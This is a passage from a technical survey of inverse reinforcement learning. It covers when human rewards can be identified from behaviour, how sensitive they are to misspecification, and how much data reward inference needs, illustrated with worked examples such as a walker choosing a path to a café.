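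In the café example, suppose q is 0.5 and everyone knows it. Shaping the reward with a potential of −4 for standing at a closed gate and 0 for every other state raises the penalty for the short path from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and removes the penalty of 4 for the closed gate. The short path is worth 7 under either reward, so both fit the same walks equally well. But if the gate is certain to be open, the probability of taking the short path is 0.731 under the original reward and 0.269 under the shaped one.

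The error comes from averaging over next states. If the extra reward depended on the state the walker reached, the short path would carry a penalty of 1 on open days and 5 on closed days, and the shaped reward would give correct predictions for any value of q. Writing the reward as a function of state and action alone replaces these two penalties with their average, 3, which is correct only while q stays at 0.5.

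Rawat and Rust give an extreme case in which V is set to 0 everywhere in the formula, leaving r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s). For the walker, this gives the long path a reward of −0.313 and the short path a reward of −1.313. The gate gets 0 because the walker has only one action there. This reward fits any softmax chooser's behaviour perfectly because it only rescales the log probabilities of their choices. It describes someone who gives the future no weight, and when the gate opens, it still predicts the short path with probability 0.269. A perfect fit to past behaviour is therefore no evidence that a reward will predict behaviour under new transitions.

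Economists met the same problem before machine learning researchers did, in *dynamic discrete choice* models, which include unseen influences on choice. Rawat and Rust trace the log-ratio inversion to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993, and list several proofs from the following decade that behaviour alone does not determine the reward. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues arrived at nearly the same model, and the same equations, by looking for the most random policy whose average features match the demonstrator's.

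Some predictions are safe despite the ambiguity. Suppose the council puts a toll of 1 on the long path and q stays at 0.5. The two paths are then equally good under both the original and the shaped reward, so the predicted probability of taking each path is one half. In general, predicting the effect of a known addition to the reward is safe as long as the transition model stays the same, because making the addition after shaping gives the same reward as making it before. Rawat and Rust cite recent work that identifies other classes of safe predictions.

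### Ways to single out one reward

One remedy is to assume that the reward of one action in each state is known. The formula for r then gives one equation per state for the unknown values V(s). These equations have a unique solution when γ is below 1, and that solution determines every other reward. Researchers often choose an action such as leaving and assume its reward is zero.

With this remedy, however, the data cannot show that an assumption is wrong. Someone who assumes that a closed gate carries no penalty will infer a penalty of 3 for the short path, fit every walk perfectly, but mispredict what happens when the gate opens.

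Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that identification becomes easier if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that their method recovers the reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state and the transitions involve no chance. Fu and colleagues' two conditions exclude much of ordinary life, where people care about how they do things and can't be sure of the outcome.

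Observing the same person under different transitions is more informative. Suppose the observer doesn't know the cost x of the short path or the extra cost c of a closed gate. At q = 0.5 the walker takes the long path 73.1% of the time, so x + 0.5c = 3. At q = 0.1 the walker takes the short path about 65% of the time, so x + 0.1c = 1.4. Solving the two equations gives x = 1 and c = 4.

Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Each environment has its own unknown value function, but the reward is the same in both, so the two formulas for r must agree for every state and action. This gives |S||A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. If the actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. Observing two people with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough, since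 the more impatient one puts more weight on immediate rewards. However, it is hard to find two people who want the same things.

It is hard to tell by inspection whether two environments differ enough, so Rolland and colleagues have the observer write the equations as a matrix and check that its rank, the number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1. They also provide a separate test for estimated models, because rank is very sensitive to small errors and the observer usually has only estimates of the transition probabilities.

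Even when the test succeeds, the estimate of c may be very sensitive to small errors in the observed frequencies. If the observer sees the walker at q = 0.5 and q = 0.49, the two equations differ by only 0.01c. Misjudging the frequency of the long path by less than one percentage point at one of these values shifts the estimate of c by about 4, as much as c itself. With q = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the same mistake shifts the estimate by about 0.1.

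A deadline can substitute for a second environment. On the last step before a known deadline, only the final reward remains, so an observer who knows it is the last step can use the log-ratios to find differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, the log-ratios also include the value of the next state. Cao and colleagues prove that changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches can identify a reward that stays the same throughout, again up to a constant. This requires every state to be reachable from the start in the same number of steps, and different plans to lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state.

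Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many environments the observer uses. *Exogenous* variables, such as the weather or stock prices, are those that neither the person's actions nor the rest of the state can influence. A walker may love sunshine, but no path makes the sun come out, so sunshine adds the same amount to the value of every plan and never affects a choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that in this case the reward is not identifiable even up to a constant. The missing information isn't needed to plan the walker's route, but it would matter to a city deciding whether to roof over the street, because the roof would change how much sun the walker gets.

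An observer may not need to recover the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits the behaviour observed in two environments leads to the best policy in a particular third one. The observer can check this condition only if they know the third environment in advance.

An observer that can control the environment can choose the conditions that reveal the most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses which of several known transition models to use for the next demonstration it requests. The paper measures how informative an environment is by how much small changes in the reward change the best policy there. Potential shaping leaves that policy unchanged, so demonstrations in that environment cannot rule out such shaping.

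How informative an environment is depends on the reward, which is unknown at first, so the algorithm starts by cycling through all the environments. Once its estimate of the reward is good enough, it picks the environment that adds the most information about the parts that are still uncertain. In the café example, after many walks at q = 0.5, it would choose a walk with the gate open over one at q = 0.49. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from using the learned reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds, however many environments are available. Some error may remain permanently in an environment outside the set. In their simulations, the algorithm needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

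The guarantees require the reward to be linear in known features and the demonstrator to follow the softmax rule with a known β. If β is wrong, the error grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator departs from the assumed behaviour. The method suits a robotics laboratory, where it is easy to change an object's weight and an expert's time is expensive. It is much less suited to learning what someone wants from life, because nobody can change a person's circumstances at will to see what happens.

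### What different kinds of evidence leave open

People can also reveal their rewards by comparing outcomes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited data of each kind would leave undetermined about the reward. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the state and action. This adds another ambiguity, because an observer of choices may learn only an action's average reward and not how the reward varies with the outcome.

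| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Softmax choices in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average |
| Error-free rankings of whole trajectories | At least the scale of the reward, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
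| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Exactly the three ambiguities listed for error-free rankings |
| Softmax comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps that nobody can reach |
| Softmax comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. Someone who always picks the better trajectory reveals only how the trajectories rank, while someone who follows the softmax rule makes more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes also shows the size of the difference. But as Skalse and colleagues stress, this depends on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. If people make mistakes for other reasons, such as fatigue, the observer will misread the frequencies.

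Comparisons between pieces of trajectories are the most informative source of data about reward, but also the least natural. They determine the reward almost completely because the pieces can be as short as a single step, and one of them can even be empty. Comparing a single step with an empty piece requires a person to judge whether that step is good or bad regardless of what it leads to, which few people could do for, say, the first metre of a path.

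A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine the best choice when outcomes depend on chance. The walker prefers the short path with an open gate (9) to the long path (8), and the long path to the short path with a closed gate (5). The ranking would be the same if a closed gate lowered the reward by only 2 instead of 4. But at q = 0.3, the short path is worth 7.8 if the reduction is 4 and 8.4 if it is 2, so the long path is best in the first case and the short path in the second. Asking the walker about lotteries can reveal the size of the reduction. If the walker is indifferent between the long path and a short path with a 25% chance of a closed gate, then a closed gate lowers the reward by four times the difference in reward between the two paths when the gate is open.

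How much these ambiguities matter depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues find that most are harmless if the goal is only to find the best policy for the environment that produced the data. Transferring the reward to a changed environment is much harder. They prove that if the data leave open how reward is divided among outcomes, the average reward of any action whose transition probabilities have changed could take any value. At q = 0.5, for example, an average reward of −3 for the short path is consistent with −1 on open days and −5 on closed ones, but also with the reverse. The result is this strong because the reward may depend on the next state. If it depends only on the state and action, this ambiguity disappears, but potential shaping remains.

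Combining data sources helps when their ambiguities differ. But in a fixed environment, most sources share the same ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Separating goals from errors

All of these results assume a known rule, such as softmax, that maps reward to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing that rule. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and have worked out that her hand probably wins. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations fit her call, even though the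 rewards they assume are exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*. A person's planner includes all of their skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. Every reward is therefore compatible with every behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour. Observing the person in more situations doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every state.

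A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then construct three absurd explanations of any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner picks whatever is most rewarding right now.
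- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever is least rewarding right now.

Any compatible explanation must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and a short extra program can turn the behaviour into any of these three explanations. They are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible explanation. Simplicity cannot determine the sign of the reward either. Given a sensible account of what someone wants and how they plan, an observer can reverse the reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of its input. The reversed account predicts the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the program.

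The claim that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that a sensible account has to specify human error in great detail. In one experiment on anchoring, having people think about the last digits of their social security number affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as an error, so behaviour alone doesn't settle that question.

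Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as program length still ranks absurd explanations among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails, because each absurd explanation has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes the three explanations above, but an explanation that combines two of them, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest, could still meet the requirement.

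One objection is that the sensible account could be the shortest program of all in a programming language with human psychology built in. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the basic steps of their construction are short. But choosing a language because it contains human psychology assumes the answer.

A better objection is that nobody needs to rely on simplicity alone. It seems safe to assume, for example, that people are much better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the explanations that a person wants nothing or always does the opposite of what they want, but not the explanation that they want to do exactly what they do, since they would then be succeeding perfectly. Ruling that out requires assuming that some actions are mistakes and specifying which ones.

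Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose looking for a minimal set of them. They point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and errors and often agree, which suggests that people share such assumptions. Examining how someone thinks could also help. If Alice makes her decisions by estimating the strength of her cards and ignores Bob's manner, she probably wants the money. But this requires knowing what the parts of her decision process represent, which is hard to determine in a human brain.

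Data from many tasks can help if the observer has extra information, such as the reward for some of the tasks. In a game with agreed rules, for example, the reward is known, so the observer can learn how the person turns rewards into behaviour and apply this to other tasks. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes across tasks, but someone who plays chess well may still plan a career badly. Another approach is to assume that the person's behaviour is close to softmax and use the data to correct the details. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis that found serious practical difficulties in learning the planner and the reward in separate steps.

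The impossibility result shows that we cannot infer what people want without assuming something about how they plan. It does not show whether modest, accurate assumptions would be enough.

### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No assumption about human planning is exactly right. Researchers call an error in the assumed link between reward and behaviour *misspecification*. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to describe fully which errors each common model of behaviour can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) characterises exactly how far behaviour may depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given limit. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

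The log-ratio formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between two actions, and once in 1,000 times their hand slips and they take the worse one. An observer who assumes pure softmax noise will estimate the gap between the actions at no more than about 6.9, because log(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9. If the worse action were fatal and the true gap were 100, the observer would still estimate 6.9. The assumed and actual behaviour differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the observer mistakes a fatal action for a moderately bad one.

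According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, experiments published in 2021 confirmed that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and found that these errors shrink as the model improves. The theoretical results therefore describe how badly inference can fail, but don't imply that it always fails that badly.

Steinhardt and Evans give examples of what an observer might overlook. Someone may take a drug that doesn't work because they believe it does, because they picked up the wrong pill, or because they want its side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. An observer who doesn't realise that an action was impossible for someone may conclude that the person was strongly against doing it.

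Steinhardt and Evans's most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work reduces her utility by 1 on whichever day she does it, and finishing brings a reward R that falls very slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice waits until the last day. They compared two programs that estimated R from her choices. One assumed that she was rational apart from softmax noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort. When she finished the paper, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned to roughly where it had started.

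The other program did better because someone had already thought of the right bias. It allowed for the possibility that Alice gives extra weight to immediate costs, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

The further away a goal is, the more a small mistake about someone's patience distorts the estimate of how much they want it. Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward of 4 now and reaching a goal in ten steps. The goal must be worth about 6.7 if γ = 0.95 and about 11.5 if γ = 0.9. If the goal is 50 steps away, it must be worth about 52 and 776 respectively.

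The available data are also often unsuitable for learning about long-term goals. Steinhardt and Evans point out that learning about a plan requires following one person for a long time, while most records are snapshots of many people. Websites follow individuals, but only online. A website may record that a student reads course notes every evening, but not the exam the student was preparing for or the internship it led to. From that record, one would naturally conclude that the student likes reading course notes.

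Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable, but not certain, that a correct account of someone's goals will eventually predict behaviour better than incorrect ones, because it also predicts the details of what the person does. For a long time, language models that treated text as a simple sequence of words made better predictions than models based on grammatical structure, even though linguists had good reasons to think that sentences have such structure. Steinhardt and Evans suggest paying special attention to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what a person does on the last day before a deadline.

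### Values that behaviour has no occasion to show

Even with a perfect model of planning, a machine can infer preferences only from choices that people have had a chance to make. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in one's bedroom. Most people feel strongly about this but have never done anything that shows it. Their behaviour also doesn't show their preferences about new technologies or disasters that have never happened. A machine that can change more of the world needs information about more of these preferences.

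Statistics about other people can fill some of these gaps. A music service can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like. But this works poorly for situations peculiar to one person, and not at all for situations nobody has been in. De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring some of a person's values from their other values. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because nearly everyone values their health and scorpions threaten it.

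He expresses the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the value of its effects on other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine lowers her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and having the flu is worth −50 to her. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 to her, even if it has no intrinsic value. An observer who concludes from her visit to the clinic that she enjoys being vaccinated will learn nothing about her other choices, whereas one who infers that she wants to avoid the flu can also predict that she will stay away from a friend who has it.

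De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss this structure because it recovers something closer to a person's overall valuation of an outcome than to the underlying reward. This agrees with the log-ratio formula, in which choices reveal differences in Q. However, the standard framework can represent Miriam's reasons with a negative reward for flu and a transition model in which the vaccine makes flu less likely. De Font-Reaulx accepts that learning methods with an explicit transition model already have the basic tools.

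The proposal has the same ambiguity as the café example. Miriam would make the same choice if she thought the vaccine cut her risk by 30 percentage points and she valued flu at only −10. Extending her values to new situations requires knowing what she believes, and some of her beliefs may be false. De Font-Reaulx mentions a person who values smoking only because they think it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether a machine should help that person smoke.

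## How much data reward inference needs

An observer with a finite record has to estimate both how often a person takes each action and what the actions lead to. Suppose the observer counts how often a softmax walker with β = 1 takes the long path to the café. After 100 walks, the estimated gap in value between the two paths will typically be off by about 0.23, and it takes 10,000 walks to reduce this error to 0.023. If the observer is also still learning how often the gate is closed, inferring the walker's rewards from the gap will add further error.

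Most of the theory of finite data makes the person simpler than this, by assuming that the demonstrator always takes a best action.

### Estimating every reward that fits

Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, a method that returns a single reward needs an extra rule for choosing it, and the amount of data it needs depends partly on that rule. Theorists avoid this by estimating the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, and leaving the choice among them for later. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit formula for this set. In an episode of H steps, a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

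r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) V′(s′) − A(s, a).

Here V and V′ can be any values for the states at this step and the next. A(s, a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The formula is potential shaping plus a penalty for the actions the demonstrator avoids.

The learner has to estimate two things in this formula, the transition probabilities and the list of actions the demonstrator takes. Metelli and colleagues measure the distance between the true set and the estimated one by how far a reward in either set can be from the nearest reward in the other. They prove that this distance is at most twice the largest value, over all states, actions and steps h, of

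(H − h + 1) × ( m + Σ |p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ),

where p̂ is the estimated transition model, and m is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the demonstrator ever takes the action and 0 otherwise. Errors in the transition model therefore do gradual damage, in proportion to the number of steps left. Errors about the demonstrator are all or nothing. It doesn't matter whether the demonstrator takes an action 10% or 90% of the time, because a perfect demonstrator who ever takes an action must consider it as good as any other.

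When the demonstrator is a person, a single accidental action can therefore exclude the person's true reward from the feasible set.

The bound also requires that the reward be free to take any value for each state, action and step. Suppose two paths lead to two gates, and the reward depends only on whether the walker finds a gate open or closed. The left gate is open 50.1% of the time and the right gate 50%. A perfect walker goes left, so an open gate must be at least as good as a closed one. But an observer who estimates that the left gate is open 49.9% of the time will conclude that a closed gate is at least as good as an open one. If the reward could also depend on the action, the observer could offset this error by adding a tiny bonus for going left.

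Metelli and colleagues found the same instability when the reward must be the same at every step, and when the best action must beat the others by a minimum margin. Such restrictions can help single out one reward when data are unlimited, but they can make the answer less stable when data are finite. Metelli and colleagues add that these rewards may still be learnable by a method other than estimating the transition model and computing the set from it.

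### When the states can be listed

The easiest setting has a simulator that returns a random next state and one of the demonstrator's actions for any state the learner chooses. For S states and A actions, Metelli and colleagues prove that every method needs at least on the order of

(H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ))

samples in the worst case to estimate the feasible set to within ε with probability 1 − δ. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H². Sampling every action equally often in every state achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, so a cleverer choice of samples can't improve much on the worst case.

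The term log(1/δ) comes from environments in which one action is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to a particular state, and the learner must find out which. The S in the brackets has the same origin as in reward-free exploration. With 100 states, S is much larger than log(1/δ), so lowering the permitted chance of failure from 5% to one in a million raises the sum in brackets only from 103 to 114.

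*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies a learner without a simulator and illustrates why it can't just ask for advice. A person may recommend the path to a carrot even though they prefer the treasure at the end of another path, because the treasure is very hard to reach. The learner has to explore the paths to find out whether that is the reason.

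Their algorithm, AceIRL, uses the data on transitions and the demonstrator to compute how uncertain the reward of each action still is, then plans routes towards the most uncertain actions. A refined version also estimates how much the next batch of episodes would reduce the uncertainty, and concentrates on policies that could still be optimal. This can save samples in favourable environments, but the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem before every batch. In the worst case, AceIRL needs about as many samples as uniform sampling with a simulator, which Lindner and colleagues put at H⁵SA/ε².

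This rate has one fewer factor of S than the lower bound above because Lindner and colleagues use an easier criterion. Metelli and colleagues explain that this criterion compares the estimated set with one reference reward at a time rather than with the worst possible one. Zhao, Wang and Bai (*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, 2024) calculate that the factor S² returns if the guarantee has to hold for all rewards at once. They also construct problems that are identical by Lindner and colleagues' measure but imply rewards that are far apart.

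Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. Their online algorithm runs reward-free exploration and then estimates the rewards from the resulting data. It needs on the order of H⁴SA log N/ε² episodes, where log N measures how varied the rewards under consideration are and is at most about S. Their lower bound is H³SA min(S, A)/ε². The two rates differ by only a factor of H if there are at least as many actions as states, but most environments have far fewer actions than states, so the gap is usually larger. The guarantee also applies only when ε is below 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶). For ten steps, 100 states and four actions, that is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, which is far smaller than any realistic application would need, so the theorem only describes how the number of episodes grows as ε approaches zero.

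Zhao and colleagues also study a learner that has only a fixed dataset. Their algorithm reduces each estimated reward by a margin that is larger where the data are thinner, so the reduced estimate is very unlikely to exceed the true value. Without this deduction, a planner would favour actions whose rewards were overestimated by chance. The number of episodes needed grows as H⁴SC* log N/ε², where C* is large if the dataset has little coverage of the places that matter for the policy under evaluation. When the data are the demonstrator's trajectories and only the demonstrator's behaviour matters, C* is 1 and H⁴ falls to H³, but the guarantee then doesn't cover places the demonstrator never goes.

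### Why linear structure is not enough

All of these rates grow with the number of states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a linear MDP removes this dependence, because d known features determine the consequences of every action. Lazzati and colleagues prove that estimating the feasible set in a linear MDP still takes a number of demonstrator samples at least proportional to the number of states. This holds even if the demonstrator always makes the same choice in a given state and the learner can ask what they would do in any state.

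*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee in a million different situations. Coffee always has reward 0, and tea has the same reward θ in every situation, so the learner has only one number to find. If the person always chooses tea, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If they choose coffee in even one situation, a perfect demonstrator must be indifferent, so θ is 0. A learner that has seen them choose tea in 999,999 situations still can't tell whether θ can be anything from 0 to 1 or must be 0.

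The linear structure limits how the environment and the reward can vary, but not how the demonstrator's choices vary from state to state. This variation is no longer an obstacle if the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy, and for that case Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm that needs on the order of H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration. Assuming the policy is known is reasonable when the demonstrator is a program that anyone can inspect, but not when it is a person.

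Weaker assumptions about the environment can't help, because they still allow every linear MDP. The 2025 paper applies this argument to several broad classes of environments that theorists use for ordinary reinforcement learning. It also proves the barrier for *linear mixture MDPs*, which have a different kind of linear structure. Estimating the feasible set efficiently therefore requires stronger assumptions than learning to act efficiently does.

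### Scoring one reward at a time

The tea drinker's one cup of coffee changes the feasible set completely, but it hardly matters to the tea drinker. If the million situations are equally likely and θ is 1, choosing coffee in one of them loses a millionth of a unit on average. Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test of feasibility with a score. For any proposed reward r, let J*(r) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve, and let J_E(r) be what the demonstrator's policy achieves. The score is

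C(r) = J*(r) − J_E(r).

It measures how much the demonstrator would be losing if r were what they wanted. Feasible rewards score 0, and a higher score means a worse fit.

In Lazzati and colleagues' example, a person can eat a muffin, a cake or some bad vegetable soup, and eats the muffin. The table gives the person's true reward and three proposed rewards.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
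|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Slight preference for cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Only soup is good | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Soup slightly better than muffin | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three proposals, although the first is almost right. The score separates the first from the second.

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm, CATY-IRL, takes a proposed reward and a threshold and reports whether the score is below the threshold. It works in two phases:

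1. It runs a reward-free exploration algorithm and stores the data. It doesn't use the demonstrations at this stage.
2. Given a reward, it adds up that reward along each demonstration and takes the average, which estimates J_E(r). It then plans with the exploration data to estimate J*(r), subtracts, and compares the result with the threshold.

The algorithm needs fewer demonstrations because it estimates only the demonstrator's average total reward, not what they do in each state. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate this average does not depend on the number of states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has ten steps, about 900 demonstrations are enough to estimate J_E(r) to within 0.5 for one proposed reward, with 97.5% confidence. About 2,300 are enough for a thousand proposed rewards at once, though even 900 demonstrations are a lot to ask of a person.

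CATY-IRL needs on the order of H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration to cover every linear reward at once in a linear MDP. Neither amount depends on the number of states. The computation is also manageable, because its exploration algorithm is efficient in linear MDPs. CATY-IRL may misclassify rewards whose scores lie within ε of the threshold, but the user can move the threshold to avoid either false acceptances or false rejections.

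CATY-IRL answers only the easier question, so it doesn't find a reward and someone has to propose one. A low score also doesn't mean a reward is safe to act on. The last reward in the table scores 0.01, the same as the nearly correct one, but a robot that maximised the last reward would serve the soup, the worst outcome for this person. Lazzati and colleagues accept this, because you can't learn how someone compares cake with soup by watching them eat muffins. Feasible rewards can have the same problem when several actions tie for best.

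The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the "only soup is good" reward by 200 reduces its score from 2 to 0.01, and a reward of zero everywhere always scores 0. Lazzati and colleagues also define a multiplicative version of the score, which is a natural fix for the scale problem, but a method still needs some other way to exclude rewards that assign the same value to everything.

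For environments with a list of states, they prove that checking arbitrary rewards takes at least on the order of

(H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ))

episodes of exploration in the worst case. They prove the same lower bound for reward-free exploration, and existing algorithms achieve it for both problems up to logarithmic factors. The formula matches the one for the feasible set, although that one counts single transitions from a simulator and measures error differently. If there are only a few candidate rewards, the S in the brackets disappears, as it does in reward-free exploration.

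A learner with enough exploration data to plan for any reward can therefore also use that data to check any reward against demonstrations. In the worst case, checking requires no more exploration than planning, up to logarithmic factors. Lazzati and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks that could use the same data, and call this *objective-free exploration*. The shared rate covers only exploration, and the demonstrations are additional data. For linear MDPs there is no matching lower bound yet, and the paper includes no experiments.

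### Other environments and fixed records

The 2025 paper extends CATY-IRL beyond linear MDPs under two sufficient conditions. A reward-free exploration algorithm must be able to estimate J*(r) for every reward from a reasonable number of episodes, and a reasonable number of demonstrations must be enough to estimate J_E(r) for every reward. Progress on reward-free exploration with richer models would therefore carry over to checking rewards, provided the rewards are not too varied for averages over the demonstrations to be reliable. Reward-free exploration with such models is still an open problem, and the paper doesn't provide a rate for the neural networks that practitioners use.

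If the learner can't explore, even unlimited data may not determine the score. Suppose every trajectory in a record takes the long path to the café, and someone proposes the usual rewards, under which the long path is worth 8 and the short path 9 − 4q. If the gate is always open, the walkers are giving up 1 unit on every trip, so the score is 1. If it is always closed, they are choosing correctly and the score is 0. The record contains no information about the gate. Lazzati and colleagues prove the general result with a similar example and propose estimating the best and worst scores that are consistent with the data. Their algorithm requires a list of states, and the amount of data it needs grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest step in the record. An action that appears once in 1,000 episodes can multiply the data needed by 1,000.

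### Demonstrators who fall short

The same paper allows for an imperfect demonstrator whose loss, compared with the best policy, lies between limits L and U, which must be known. The score then becomes how far this loss is from that range. The required amounts of data stay the same, but more rewards are compatible with the behaviour.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that imperfect demonstrators can also be more informative than perfect ones. They study several demonstrators, each with a declared upper limit on how much they lose, and keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. Suppose the gate is closed half the time and the observer wants to know the extra penalty c for a closed gate. The short path is worth 9 − 0.5c and the long path 8. One walker takes the long path and loses at most 0.5, which implies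 that c is at least 1. Another takes the short path and loses at most 1.5, so c is at most 5. A perfect walker on the long path would show only that c is at least 2, which leaves c with no upper limit.

The method depends on the declared limits being true. If c is really 4, the second walker loses 1 by taking the short path. A declared limit of 0.5 for this walker would imply that c is at most 3, which rules out the true value. A very loose limit would be safe but uninformative.

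Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and they work out exactly when it shrinks the set. They also give two guarantees about how poor the truly optimal policy could look under any remaining reward. The first says that the loss is at most the average declared limit plus the total difference between how often the optimal policy and some weighted mixture of the demonstrators visit each state and action. No single demonstrator has to be good, as long as the mixture visits each state and action about as often as the optimal policy does. The second guarantee holds even if no mixture is near-optimal, provided that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit is tight enough to exclude it. A finite number of demonstrators can meet this condition, but checking it would require knowing the optimal behaviour.

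These results are for rewards scaled to add up to 1 over all states and actions, so in a large environment most rewards are tiny and a loss that looks small may be serious. The guarantees also assume that the transition model and the demonstrators' exact visit frequencies are known, so they don't establish how many demonstrations are enough. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which the bound from their first guarantee is as close to zero as they like, while a softmax-based method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators still make an error of fixed size.

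### Demonstrators who are still learning

People often reveal their preferences while they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service user who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer sees the user's situations and choices but not how much the user enjoys each film.

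One version of their model assumes only that the learner's *regret*, its total loss compared with the best policy, is at most f(T) after T steps, where f grows more slowly than T. The observer can then simply guess that the best action in each state is whatever the learner did there last time. Following these guesses leads to a total loss of at most |S| + f(T), so the observer does nearly as well as the learner.

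But the observer can't learn much else. Someone who watches thrillers from the first day might like every genre equally or hate everything except thrillers, and both fit the assumption. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the observer's total error in estimating the size of the rewards then grows in proportion to T, so watching for longer doesn't help. Knowing only the best action is of little use if that action becomes unavailable.

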